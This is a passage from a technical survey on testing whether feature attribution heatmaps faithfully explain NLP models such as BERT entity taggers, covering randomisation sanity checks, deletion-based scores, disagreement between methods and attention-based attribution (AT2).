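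Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used actors' names as more natural planted evidence. They put one actor's name into positive film reviews and another's into negative ones, in only 0.3% of the training data, and fine-tuned GPT-2. When the "negative" actor appeared in a positive review, accuracy fell from 84% to 54%. The name clearly influenced the model's predictions, but the rest of the review still affected them.

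They then compared each method's scores for the planted name with its scores for a random name in the same review. LIME and their own method, which traces the behavior of individual attention heads back to the input, distinguished the planted name from the random one better than integrated gradients did. So LIME, which had worked with planted tokens, also worked with a weaker clue made of ordinary words, at least in this one task.

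An entity-tagging test could weaken its marker in a similar way, by changing the tags in only 80% of the sentences with "zorp". The tagger would then have to weigh the marker against the name and the context. The right score for "zorp" would differ from sentence to sentence, but replacing it with "blick" would measure its effect in each one.

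## Randomised models: does the heatmap change when the model does?

Planting a rule requires a specially trained model. An easier test, which works on any tagger already in use, is to replace the tagger's learned weights with random numbers, make the heatmap again and compare it with the original. If the two look the same, the heatmap can't be showing what the tagger learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed this test for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one version they randomised the layers cumulatively, starting from the output layer. In another they randomised a single layer at a time and left the others as trained. They also trained new models on images with shuffled labels, and these models memorised over 95% of the labels but did no better than chance on new images.

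Plain gradient heatmaps changed in all these tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, produced heatmaps that hardly changed when the weights were random. These heatmaps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained model.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the scores kept their signs. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the absolute scores still correlated with the original ones. The rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost at once. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input, so the shape of the input remains visible even when the gradient is noise.

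### Why some heatmaps ignore the last layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested methods that replace the gradient with their own rules for passing relevance back. Most of them failed, including a common version of LRP that passes on only positive shares. The argument has four steps:

1. At each layer, the rule fixes what share of a unit's relevance goes to each unit below.
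2. If no share is negative, every layer mixes the relevance it receives, much like stirring paint.
3. After enough layers, the mixture is almost the same wherever the relevance started.
4. The last layers can then change only the overall size or sign of the scores, and scaling the heatmap removes any difference in size.

Suppose every layer has two units, A and B. Unit A passes 70% of its relevance to A in the layer below and 30% to B, while unit B passes 40% to A and 60% to B. One tag's relevance starts entirely in A, and the other's starts entirely in B.

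| Layers passed | Relevance in A, first tag | Relevance in A, second tag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.610 | 0.520 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.556 |

After ten layers both figures are 0.571, and the heatmaps of the two tags are identical. The product of the layers' matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector.

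Negative shares can prevent this. If A passes on 1.2 and −0.2, and B passes on −0.5 and 1.5, the difference between the two tags grows from 1 to 1.7 after one layer and to 2.89 after two. The epsilon rule, which Arras and colleagues used on text, keeps negative shares, so the argument does not apply to it. DeepLIFT also passed the test.

On VGG-16, an image classifier, the positive-only version of LRP produced almost the same heatmap for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". A tagger's heatmaps for B-ORG and B-PER at "Ford" could be just as hard to tell apart. According to Sixt and colleagues, subtracting one heatmap from the other does not solve the underlying problem. They did not test transformers such as BERT.

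They also found that a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code had kept the guided backpropagation heatmaps unchanged even when early layers were randomised. The method does respond to randomising early layers, but barely to randomising late ones. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such heatmaps as showing the input information that a network uses, not a score for each input. If that is right, the heatmaps might show which words a tagger used but not which tag those words favoured.

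### Noise, layer order and the choice of task

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) compares the randomisation test with a test that blurs the highest-scoring regions of an image. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly on the randomisation test but clearly better than the gradient methods on the blurring test.

Part of the reason is that noisy heatmaps score well on the randomisation test. A heatmap of random numbers passes perfectly, because two sets of random numbers are uncorrelated. Gradients in deep networks are noisy too. To reduce this effect, *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) averaged each heatmap over 50 slightly altered copies of the image. The gradient methods then did worse, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. But the largest gap between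 methods on the similarity scale, where 1 means identical, shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another network. So the noise that averaging removes explains only a small part of the gap.

The order of randomisation also matters. If the lower layers ignore a patch of grass in an image, random layers above them receive no information about it, so a faithful heatmap leaves the grass blank before and after randomisation. Skip (residual) connections preserve even more of the original model's behaviour. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of an image network with them, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful heatmap should stay much the same. Hedström and colleagues recommend randomising from the bottom up, or comparing heatmaps only once the whole network is random.

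Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute the similarity between heatmaps from trained and random networks to the choice of images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so both networks may highlight it. They joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to classify only the object from one group of classes. With guided backpropagation, the random network's heatmap covered both photographs, while the trained network's covered only the espresso.

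This doesn't contradict Sixt and colleagues, because the networks compared also differed in their early layers, and a method can respond to those layers while ignoring the last ones. The experiment does show that a sentence with several names is a better test for a tagger than one with a single name and little else.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should only establish whether randomisation has an effect, not rank the methods that pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise calls passing necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a programmer reverses the sign of every score from a method that produces faithful heatmaps. Every word that supports the tag now appears as evidence against it, but the test result stays the same because the signs change in both heatmaps being compared.

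### Results on text

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, randomised a BERT sentiment classifier layer by layer from the top. The median cosine similarity between the integrated-gradients heatmaps before and after randomisation was close to zero. They attribute the difference from image heatmaps to software summing the signed scores within each embedding, which largely cancels out the effect of multiplying by the input. They used only ten texts and ten randomisations per layer.

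Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, found much less change. They used four BERT-type encoders on four datasets and randomised only the classification layers on top. For each pair of heatmaps, they took the highest-scoring quarter of the tokens in each and divided the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either. As a reference, they also compared two trained models that differed only in the random starting weights of those layers. The table gives average percentages over the 16 encoder-dataset combinations.

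| Method | Two trained models | Trained and randomised model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| SHAP | 65 | 29 |

Two random selections would overlap by about 14%. An overlap of 69% means that roughly four in five of the top tokens are the same, so randomising the top layers changed the gradient heatmaps no more than retraining did. Only SHAP clearly distinguished randomising from retraining, though its average includes one exception, an overlap of 85% for RoBERTa on long film reviews.

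For the gradient-based methods, Zafar and colleagues used norms, which have no sign, and left the encoder intact. Either choice could explain why their heatmaps changed less than those of Kokhlikyan and colleagues. For integrated gradients, the use of norms seems the more likely reason, since the signed heatmaps became dissimilar as soon as the top layer was random.

Zafar and colleagues also count it as a failure that heatmaps of the randomised model predicted its behaviour better than random scores did. This seems mistaken, because some words still affect a randomised model's output more than others, and a faithful method should identify those words.

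An average over all words can hide a fault that affects only some of them. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) examined input marginalisation, a form of leave-one-out that replaces a word with BERT's suggestions and averages the results. In "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher", BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979, so the method mostly replaces the word with itself. The word's relevance score was close to zero, and it stayed there when they randomised the classifier three times. In a tagger's heatmap, "Francisco" after "San" would probably score near zero for the same reason, even if the tagger relied on it heavily.

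### A randomisation test for an entity tagger

These text models give one label to a whole text. Image object detectors are closer to taggers because they make several predictions per input. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends the tests to object detectors and reports that explanations of one, EfficientDet-D0, pass them.

For a BERT tagger, the test could work like this:

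1. Make a heatmap with signed scores for the B-ORG logit at "Ford".
2. Make three kinds of randomised tagger: one with a random final layer, one with random embeddings and a random lower half of the encoder, and one that is random throughout. Make ten of each with different random numbers.
3. Explain the B-ORG logit at "Ford" in every copy, whatever tag the copy predicts there.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between each new heatmap and the original, first with all tokens and then without "Ford".
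5. Fine-tune a second tagger from a different random start and compare its heatmap with the original in the same way.

The copy with a random final layer shows whether a method ignores the end of the network, the fault that Sixt and colleagues found. If the tagger has a CRF layer, its transition scores need randomising only when the target includes them.

The third step keeps the target tag the same, even if the random tagger predicts another. If it predicted I-LOC at "Ford", a heatmap for I-LOC could differ from the original just because the tag changed. The method would then seem sensitive to the weights when it is only sensitive to the choice of tag.

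### Leaving out the labelled token

A trained tagger often relies mostly on the name, so "Ford" is dark in the original heatmap. The word may well be dark in the random tagger's heatmap too, because the residual connections still carry its vector to the position where the tagger predicts B-ORG. Other words can affect the score only through attention, and random attention weights may leave each of them with little influence.

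If so, "Ford" really does matter most in the random tagger, and a method that colours it dark is right. The experiments of Binder and colleagues on skip connections support this reasoning, but they concern images. These invented scores show what it would do to the comparison:

| Token | Trained tagger | Random tagger |
|---|---|---|
| Maria | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Lopez | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| works | 0.06 | 0.02 |
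| at | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Ford | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| in | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Detroit | −0.01 | −0.01 |

With all seven tokens, the rank correlation is 0.39. Without "Ford" it is 0.03, so the context scores are almost unrelated. Cosine similarity, which gives large scores more influence, falls from 0.94 to 0.08 when "Ford" is removed. A developer who used cosine similarity on all seven tokens would conclude that the method had failed badly.

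The effect on rank correlation depends on sentence length. If the labelled token ranks first in both heatmaps and the other ranks are unrelated, the expected correlation for n tokens is 3/(n + 1), which is 0.38 for seven tokens and 0.14 for twenty. For a name such as "Maria Lopez", repeating the calculation without either name token would be sensible, because the neighbouring part of the name may also stay dark.

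### How low is low enough?

The second trained tagger provides the baseline. A method passes if the heatmap correlation between the trained and random taggers, excluding the labelled token, is clearly lower than the correlation between the two trained taggers.

The second correlation may be low as well. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a speech model nine times with different random seeds. Average accuracy was at least 99% on every task, yet in most conditions the heatmaps of two models shared less than 60% of their top-scoring features. Agreement was acceptable only when the method altered whole words and the task depended on particular words. If the heatmaps of two taggers agree this little, either the method is unreliable or the taggers rely on different clues, and the randomisation test can't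 show which.

Heatmaps from LIME and sampled versions of SHAP can differ between runs on the same tagger, so the test also needs to compare two heatmaps from the original model. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) does this. In its experiments on images and a table of wine data, methods that remove features passed the randomisation test reliably.

### Shuffled labels

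Shuffling only the entity types in a training set, while leaving each entity's boundaries in place, is a better test for taggers than shuffling all the tags. One mention of Ford becomes a person and the next a location. Shuffling all the tags would give most names the tag O, since most tokens have it, and the sequences would break the BIO rules.

A tagger trained on this data can still learn which words are names, but it can only memorise their types. The heatmap for B-ORG against O at "Ford" may therefore stay much the same, which would not count against the method. The heatmap for B-ORG against B-PER should change, because the new tagger could not learn from this data that "works at" indicates a company.

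## Deleting the highlighted words and comparing methods with each other

Randomising a tagger shows whether a heatmap depends on what the tagger has learned, but not whether the highlighted words matter for the tag. A more direct test is to hide those words, without changing the tagger, and measure how much the prediction changes.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues introduced the two most widely used scores for this test in 2020. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, restate the definitions. If f is the probability of the predicted label, x the full text and R the set of highlighted words, then

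- comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R);
- sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone).

High comprehensiveness means the prediction depended on the highlighted words. Low sufficiency is good, because it means these words are almost enough by themselves to produce the prediction.

A new imaginary tagger gives B-ORG a probability of 0.92 at "Ford" in "Maria Lopez works at Ford in Detroit". The two darkest words on the heatmap are "Ford" and "at". Masking both lowers the probability to 0.15, so comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.15 = 0.77. Masking the other five words instead leaves a probability of 0.70, so sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.70 = 0.22.

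Both results depend on how many words count as highlighted. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, therefore average over every possible number. For a text of L words, their version of comprehensiveness is

κ = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [f(x) − f(x without the top l words)]

where l runs from 0 to L. The sufficiency formula has the same form, with the top l words alone in place of the text without them.

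These averages depend only on how the heatmap ranks the words. A heatmap with scores of 0.52, 0.12 and 0.06 gets the same result as one with 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, although a reader would draw very different conclusions from the two. The test can therefore confirm that "at" should be darker than "works", but not by how much.

The two scores can also favour different heatmaps. Suppose two words give the same strong clue and a third gives a different, weaker one. Highlighting both copies of the strong clue scores better on comprehensiveness, because masking them removes that clue completely. Highlighting one copy and the weaker clue may score better on sufficiency, because together they preserve more of the evidence. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the scores can disagree in this way, and argue that developers have to decide what a heatmap should show before choosing a score. For a tagger,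 the heatmap might be meant to show that the tag would disappear without the highlighted words, or that those words alone would produce it.

### Why the name needs its own score

A tagger often relies mostly on the name, so a heatmap can score well by highlighting the name and nothing else of value. These are more invented results for the same tagger:

| Highlighted words | Probability with these masked | Probability with only these visible | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
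|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, at | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Ford | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Ford, Detroit | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.34 |

The last heatmap is wrong about the context, since "Detroit" has almost no effect, but it still reaches 73% of the first heatmap's comprehensiveness. A program that always coloured the labelled word, without running the tagger, would do just as well. It would also do well on real data, since in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments on CoNLL-2003, hiding the labelled token must have removed BERT's correct tag for at least 29% of entity tokens.

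Scoring name tokens and context tokens separately makes it easy to tell the good heatmap from the bad one. The name gets 0.57, the effect of masking it alone. For the context, the developer can keep "Ford" masked and mask one more word. Masking "at" lowers the probability by 0.20, from 0.35 to 0.15, while masking "Detroit" raises it by 0.01.

However, the tagger may use the context more than usual when the name is hidden. The developer should repeat the test with the name visible, where "at" may have a smaller effect, and compare both results with those for randomly chosen context words.

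### Is the masked text too strange?

The concern about unfamiliar input applies to both scores. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) measured how unfamiliar altered text is to a model. The study used two versions of the language model Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned for each classification task and one trained to follow instructions in general. A text counted as unfamiliar if the model gave it a lower probability than it gave 99% of the original sentences.

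The researchers hid the highlighted words in film-review sentences by deleting them, replacing them with an unknown-word token, replacing them with a mask token, or blocking attention to them. For the fine-tuned model, at most 2.3% of the altered texts were strange. For the instruction-tuned model, the share ranged from 19.9% to 99.8%, depending on how they hid the words and which method had highlighted them.

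This result is less reassuring than it seems for entity taggers, most of which are fine-tuned. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also cite evidence that fine-tuning makes models worse at detecting unusual text, so a fine-tuned model may fail to detect that a sentence is strange and still give an unreliable prediction for it. Their comparison of rankings is better evidence. With the fine-tuned model, the explanation methods ranked similarly however the words were hidden, so the choice of mask token probably matters less there.

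### Edits that keep the text natural

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's remedy is to replace the highlighted words with others that fit the sentence. Their test works like this:

1. Train a second language model, the editor, to fill gaps in a text so that the result matches a given label.
2. Mask the 10% of tokens with the highest attribution scores.
3. Ask the editor to fill the gaps with words that suit the model's second choice of label.
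4. If the prediction does not change, mask another 10%, up to a limit of 50%.

An explanation method does well if the editor needs to change few tokens. With these edits, only 1.3–10.9% of the film-review sentences were unusual inputs for the instruction-tuned model. The table gives the average percentage of tokens masked for the fine-tuned model, using the smallest of three editors and 200 texts per dataset.

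| Method | Film-review sentences | Whole film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.4 | 31.0 | 42.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 |
| SHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 |
| Random scores | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 |

The gradient norm and leave-one-out clearly beat random scores on film reviews, but SHAP and integrated gradients did not. On news topics, every method was within two points of random. The result for integrated gradients may partly reflect its settings, because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used five points on the line from the baseline to the input, far fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend.

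They tested only classification. In a tagger, the editor could turn "works at Ford" into "works with Ford" and change B-ORG to B-PER. It should leave the name unchanged, because a new name would have its own correct tag. Even then, the editor could put "Mr" before "Ford" and change the tag regardless of which word had been there. The edit would show that the position influences the tag, but not that "at" was evidence for an organisation. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh mention a related risk, that the editor may exploit the model's shortcuts.

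### Softer masks and training on masks

Another remedy removes only part of each word. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) describes "soft" versions of both scores, which Zhao and Aletras proposed in 2023. If a word has a relevance score of 0.8, soft comprehensiveness sets each number in its embedding to zero with a probability of 0.8, and soft sufficiency keeps each number with that probability. The result is arguably no more natural than a mask token, since no word has an embedding made mostly of zeros.

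The amount removed also depends on how a method spreads its scores. Scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 for three words remove 90% of the numbers on average, while scores of 1.0, 0.2 and 0.0 remove 40%, although both rank the words the same way. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) calls comparisons between methods with such different scores potentially unfair and corrects for the expected loss of information.

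Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested eight explanation methods on a sentiment classifier for film reviews using *EvalxNLP*, a software library for comparing such methods. Their results fit this objection. The two methods with the highest soft comprehensiveness, plain gradients (0.251) and a version of SHAP that includes interactions between words (0.185), also had the most evenly spread scores. They name DeepLIFT as the most faithful method, especially on the soft scores, but in their own table its soft comprehensiveness is only 0.095, and plain gradients also beat it on soft sufficiency.

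Training the model on masked text, as Madsen and colleagues do, addresses the cause of the problem, but the training has to include texts with as many masks as the test will use. The sufficiency test in the "Ford" example hides five of seven words, or 71%, whereas BERT's original training selected only 15% of tokens for prediction. Fine-tuning a tagger with a few masks per sentence might therefore be enough for the comprehensiveness test but not for the sufficiency test.

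### Retraining after deletion

ROAR, a test from 2019, also makes training and test texts alike, by deleting the highest-scoring features from both. It then trains a new model on what remains and measures how far accuracy falls. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their framework because it changes the model. The EXSEQREG retraining experiment had the same problem.

With taggers, the positions of the deleted words can also give away the tag. Suppose a heatmap method highlights the word before a name mainly when the tagger predicts an organisation. After deletion, the training data would contain more masks before organisations than before people, and the new tagger could learn that a mask before a name suggests B-ORG. Its accuracy would then stay high even though the heatmaps had correctly identified the evidence the original tagger used. Random masks don't have this problem, because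 their positions carry no information about the tag.

### Searching for the best score

If comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation, a program could search for the ranking of words that scores best on them. Zhou and Shah did this for a RoBERTa sentiment classifier on film-review sentences, using comprehensiveness minus sufficiency as the target. A 19-word sentence has about 10¹⁷ possible rankings, too many to try, so they used beam search, which builds a ranking one word at a time and keeps only the most promising partial rankings, in their case 100.

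| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Gradient norm | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random scores | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

Beam search did best on both scores. Zhou and Shah found no strong evidence that the search, which is built to do well on this test, exploits it by, for example, finding combinations of deletions that confuse the model. The search also did well on average on other deletion measures, and it was competitive in tests where the researchers knew the relevant words in advance.

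Some measures don't need a search. One of them correlates the attribution scores with the effect of deleting each word separately. Leave-one-out always gets 1.0 on this measure because its scores are those effects.

The results in the table may also depend on how closely a method resembles the test. LIME computes its scores by removing many words at once, as the test does, which may explain part of LIME's lead over leave-one-out and the gradient norm. The gradient norm ranked last among the real methods in this test but first or second on all three datasets with natural edits. The models and datasets also differ, so the form of the test is only one possible reason for the difference in rank.

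### How far methods agree

Some researchers have avoided deletion by checking whether a new method agrees with established ones. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, examined this practice on five datasets, with 500 texts from each and three training runs per model. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two methods put all words in the same order, 0 if their orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. These are some results for DistilBERT:

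| Methods compared | Film-review sentences | Whole film reviews | Sentence pairs (MNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

A τ of 0.05 means that two methods agree on which word matters more in only 52.5% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement was much higher between Grad-SHAP and integrated gradients and between Deep-SHAP and DeepLIFT, but in each pair the first method builds on the second and shares most of its mathematics. Agreement was substantially higher on an LSTM than on DistilBERT.

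Kendall's τ weights every pair of words equally, so methods that agree on the two decisive words can still score low if they order the nearly white words differently. Even so, values this low mean that a developer who switches from LIME to DeepLIFT should expect a different heatmap.

Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using agreement between methods to evaluate attention-based explanations. They suggest trying several methods and asking people which explanations match their intuition. That would select the most plausible heatmap, but Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the most plausible heatmap need not be the most faithful.

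### Nouns, determiners and phrases

In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) looked for a linguistic cause of the disagreement between methods. They compared the four highest-scoring tokens in each heatmap across six methods, using a DistilBERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another.

The methods highlighted different kinds of tokens. Punctuation marks made up about 10% of the top tokens for integrated gradients, gradient times input and a combination of the two, but not for the other methods. The contrast was clearest in phrases such as "the ships". In 899 of the 1,951 two-word phrases where the plain gradient picked the noun, gradient times input picked the determiner, such as "the".

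Two methods that highlight different words of the same phrase may still be identifying the same evidence. Kamp and colleagues therefore compared phrases as well as tokens, this time letting the number of highlighted tokens vary with the heatmap. On their scale, 0.5 means no overlap and 1 means identical selections. Average agreement was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for phrases. Random selections rose only from 0.54 to 0.57, so the methods seem to agree more when compared by phrase.

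However, most of that improvement may come from the choice of baseline. The random figures are based on four highlighted tokens per text, but the variable rule often selected more, up to an average of 7.3 for integrated gradients, and larger selections overlap more by chance. Kamp and colleagues also computed baselines by shuffling each method's own scores, which keeps the number of selected tokens realistic. These baselines average about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases, and real agreement is about 0.03 higher in both cases.

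Comparing phrases would also hide differences that are important in entity tagging. "Mr Ford" is one phrase, so a heatmap that colours "Mr" and one that colours "Ford" would count as agreeing, even though one attributes the person tag to the title and the other to the name. This difference matters when the tagger processes an unfamiliar surname. Kamp and colleagues themselves warn that the choice between tokens and phrases should depend on the task.

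### Is the odd one out wrong?

Disagreement between two methods does not by itself show which one is wrong. They can differ because they measure different things, such as the effect of deleting a word and the effect of slightly changing its embedding. They can also agree because they share a fault.

In the 2024 study, Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that the majority is more likely to be faithful, since independent methods seldom make the same mistake. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) provide some support for this in *Explanation Bias is a Product*. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type, on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. No position in the sequence could be informative, so a method that kept highlighting the same positions had to be biased, either by itself or through the model. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method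 that differed most from the others also had the strongest position bias. This was usually the plain gradient.

These models had learned nothing, so the result may not apply to a working tagger. When Bastings and colleagues planted a clear rule for BERT to follow, the gradient norm was the best method. Kamp, Bakker and Blok trained both models to detect statements about causes. On texts with such statements, the most unusual and most biased method was integrated gradients for BERT and SHAP for ModernBERT. A developer therefore can't label one method unreliable and avoid it in every case.

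Comprehensiveness and sufficiency didn't reveal the bias either. Both were close to zero for every method on the random data, because hiding a token hardly changes the output of a model that doesn't use the tokens. A tagger may behave the same way when it gives "the" an O tag with near certainty. If hiding a single word can't change that tag, deletion scores won't separate a good heatmap from a bad one.

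### Different winners on different measures

In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025) compared explanations that highlight single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of phrases. They used BERT and BART models for two tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and checking claims against evidence. Each type of explanation came in three versions, based on Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients. Across both models and both tasks, this gives 12 comparisons per measure.

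| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Single tokens best in 7 of 12, token pairs in 5 |
| Sufficiency | Phrase pairs best in 7 of 12, single tokens in 3 |
| Helping a second model predict the first one's answers | Phrase pairs best in 9 of 12 |
| Agreement with human annotations | Both kinds of pairs better than single tokens |

Sun and colleagues count label changes instead of probability changes, and in their version higher sufficiency is better. They also gave each type of explanation the same number of tokens to hide or keep. Otherwise, phrase pairs would have had an advantage on comprehensiveness just because they contain more words.

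Phrase pairs never scored highest on comprehensiveness. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the extra words in phrases, which make the explanation more coherent but often do not contribute to the prediction. They also attribute the phrase pairs' good sufficiency scores to this coherence. If they are right, those scores may partly reflect how the model handles fragments rather than how well the explanation identifies evidence. On the claim-checking task, though, phrase pairs scored little or no better than random selections on sufficiency.

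The pairs always connected the two parts of the input, such as a claim and its evidence. An entity tagger takes only one text as input, but a developer could pair the name with a phrase from its context, such as "Ford" with "works at". Nobody has shown that this would produce more faithful explanations than colouring the three words separately.

None of these comparisons covers entity tagging. Li and colleagues (2026) compared LIME with SHAP on token labels, but they measured stability and the weight on entity boundaries, not the effect of deleting words. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compares several attribution methods by masking the top tokens, but the comparison uses a generative model on factual recall, question answering and sentiment.

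### AT2 and entity extraction by generative models

A generative language model extracts entities by writing them out, for example as "Ford: organisation". It does not tag the word "Ford" in the input, so the target score is the probability of the words it writes. Explaining one answer by removing parts of the input can take dozens of model runs.

AT2, the method that Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, propose, does most of this work in advance. A language model has many attention heads, and only some of them attend to the words that influence the output. AT2 learns how much to trust each head. The score of input token i is

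score(i) = Σ θₕ · aₕ(i)

where aₕ(i) is the attention that head h pays to token i, averaged over the generated words, and θₕ is the learned weight of that head.

To find the weights θ, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and removed random input tokens from each one 32 times, taking out half of the tokens on average. They then chose the weights whose scores best predicted how these removals changed the probability of the output. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model but only has to be done once. Afterwards, explaining a new output takes less than half the time of a single run.

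In tests on question answering, summaries and the reasoning steps a model writes before its answer, AT2 consistently beat gradients and a plain average of all attention heads. It did about as well as a LIME-like method that needs at least 32 runs per explanation. Weights learned from general instructions worked almost as well as weights learned from the task itself, so a developer might not need a special training set for entity extraction.

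One of their tests adds up the scores of a random set of tokens and checks whether the total predicts the effect of removing that set. Unlike comprehensiveness, this test uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. But AT2 was trained on the same kind of removal. Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove tokens by blocking attention to them, and in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's experiments this made 63–81% of the texts unusual for an instruction-tuned model. AT2 could therefore predict the effects of removal accurately but be of little use for predicting the effects of natural changes to the text.

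By contrast, *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) trains a small network to turn BERT's attention into the highlights that human or AI annotators would choose. Its highlights are plausible, since they matched annotators' choices better than those of 13 other methods on three classification tasks. Only AT2 is trained on how a word affects the model.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not test entity extraction, where the target must be chosen carefully. If the target is the whole phrase "Ford: organisation", much of the score will go to "Ford" in the source text because the model copied the name from there. A developer who wants to explain the type should use only the probability of "organisation", given everything before it. AT2 allows this, since the target can be any part of the output. But by then the model has already written "Ford" in its answer, so to measure how much the name contributes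 to the type, the developer would have to hide both that copy and the one in the source text.
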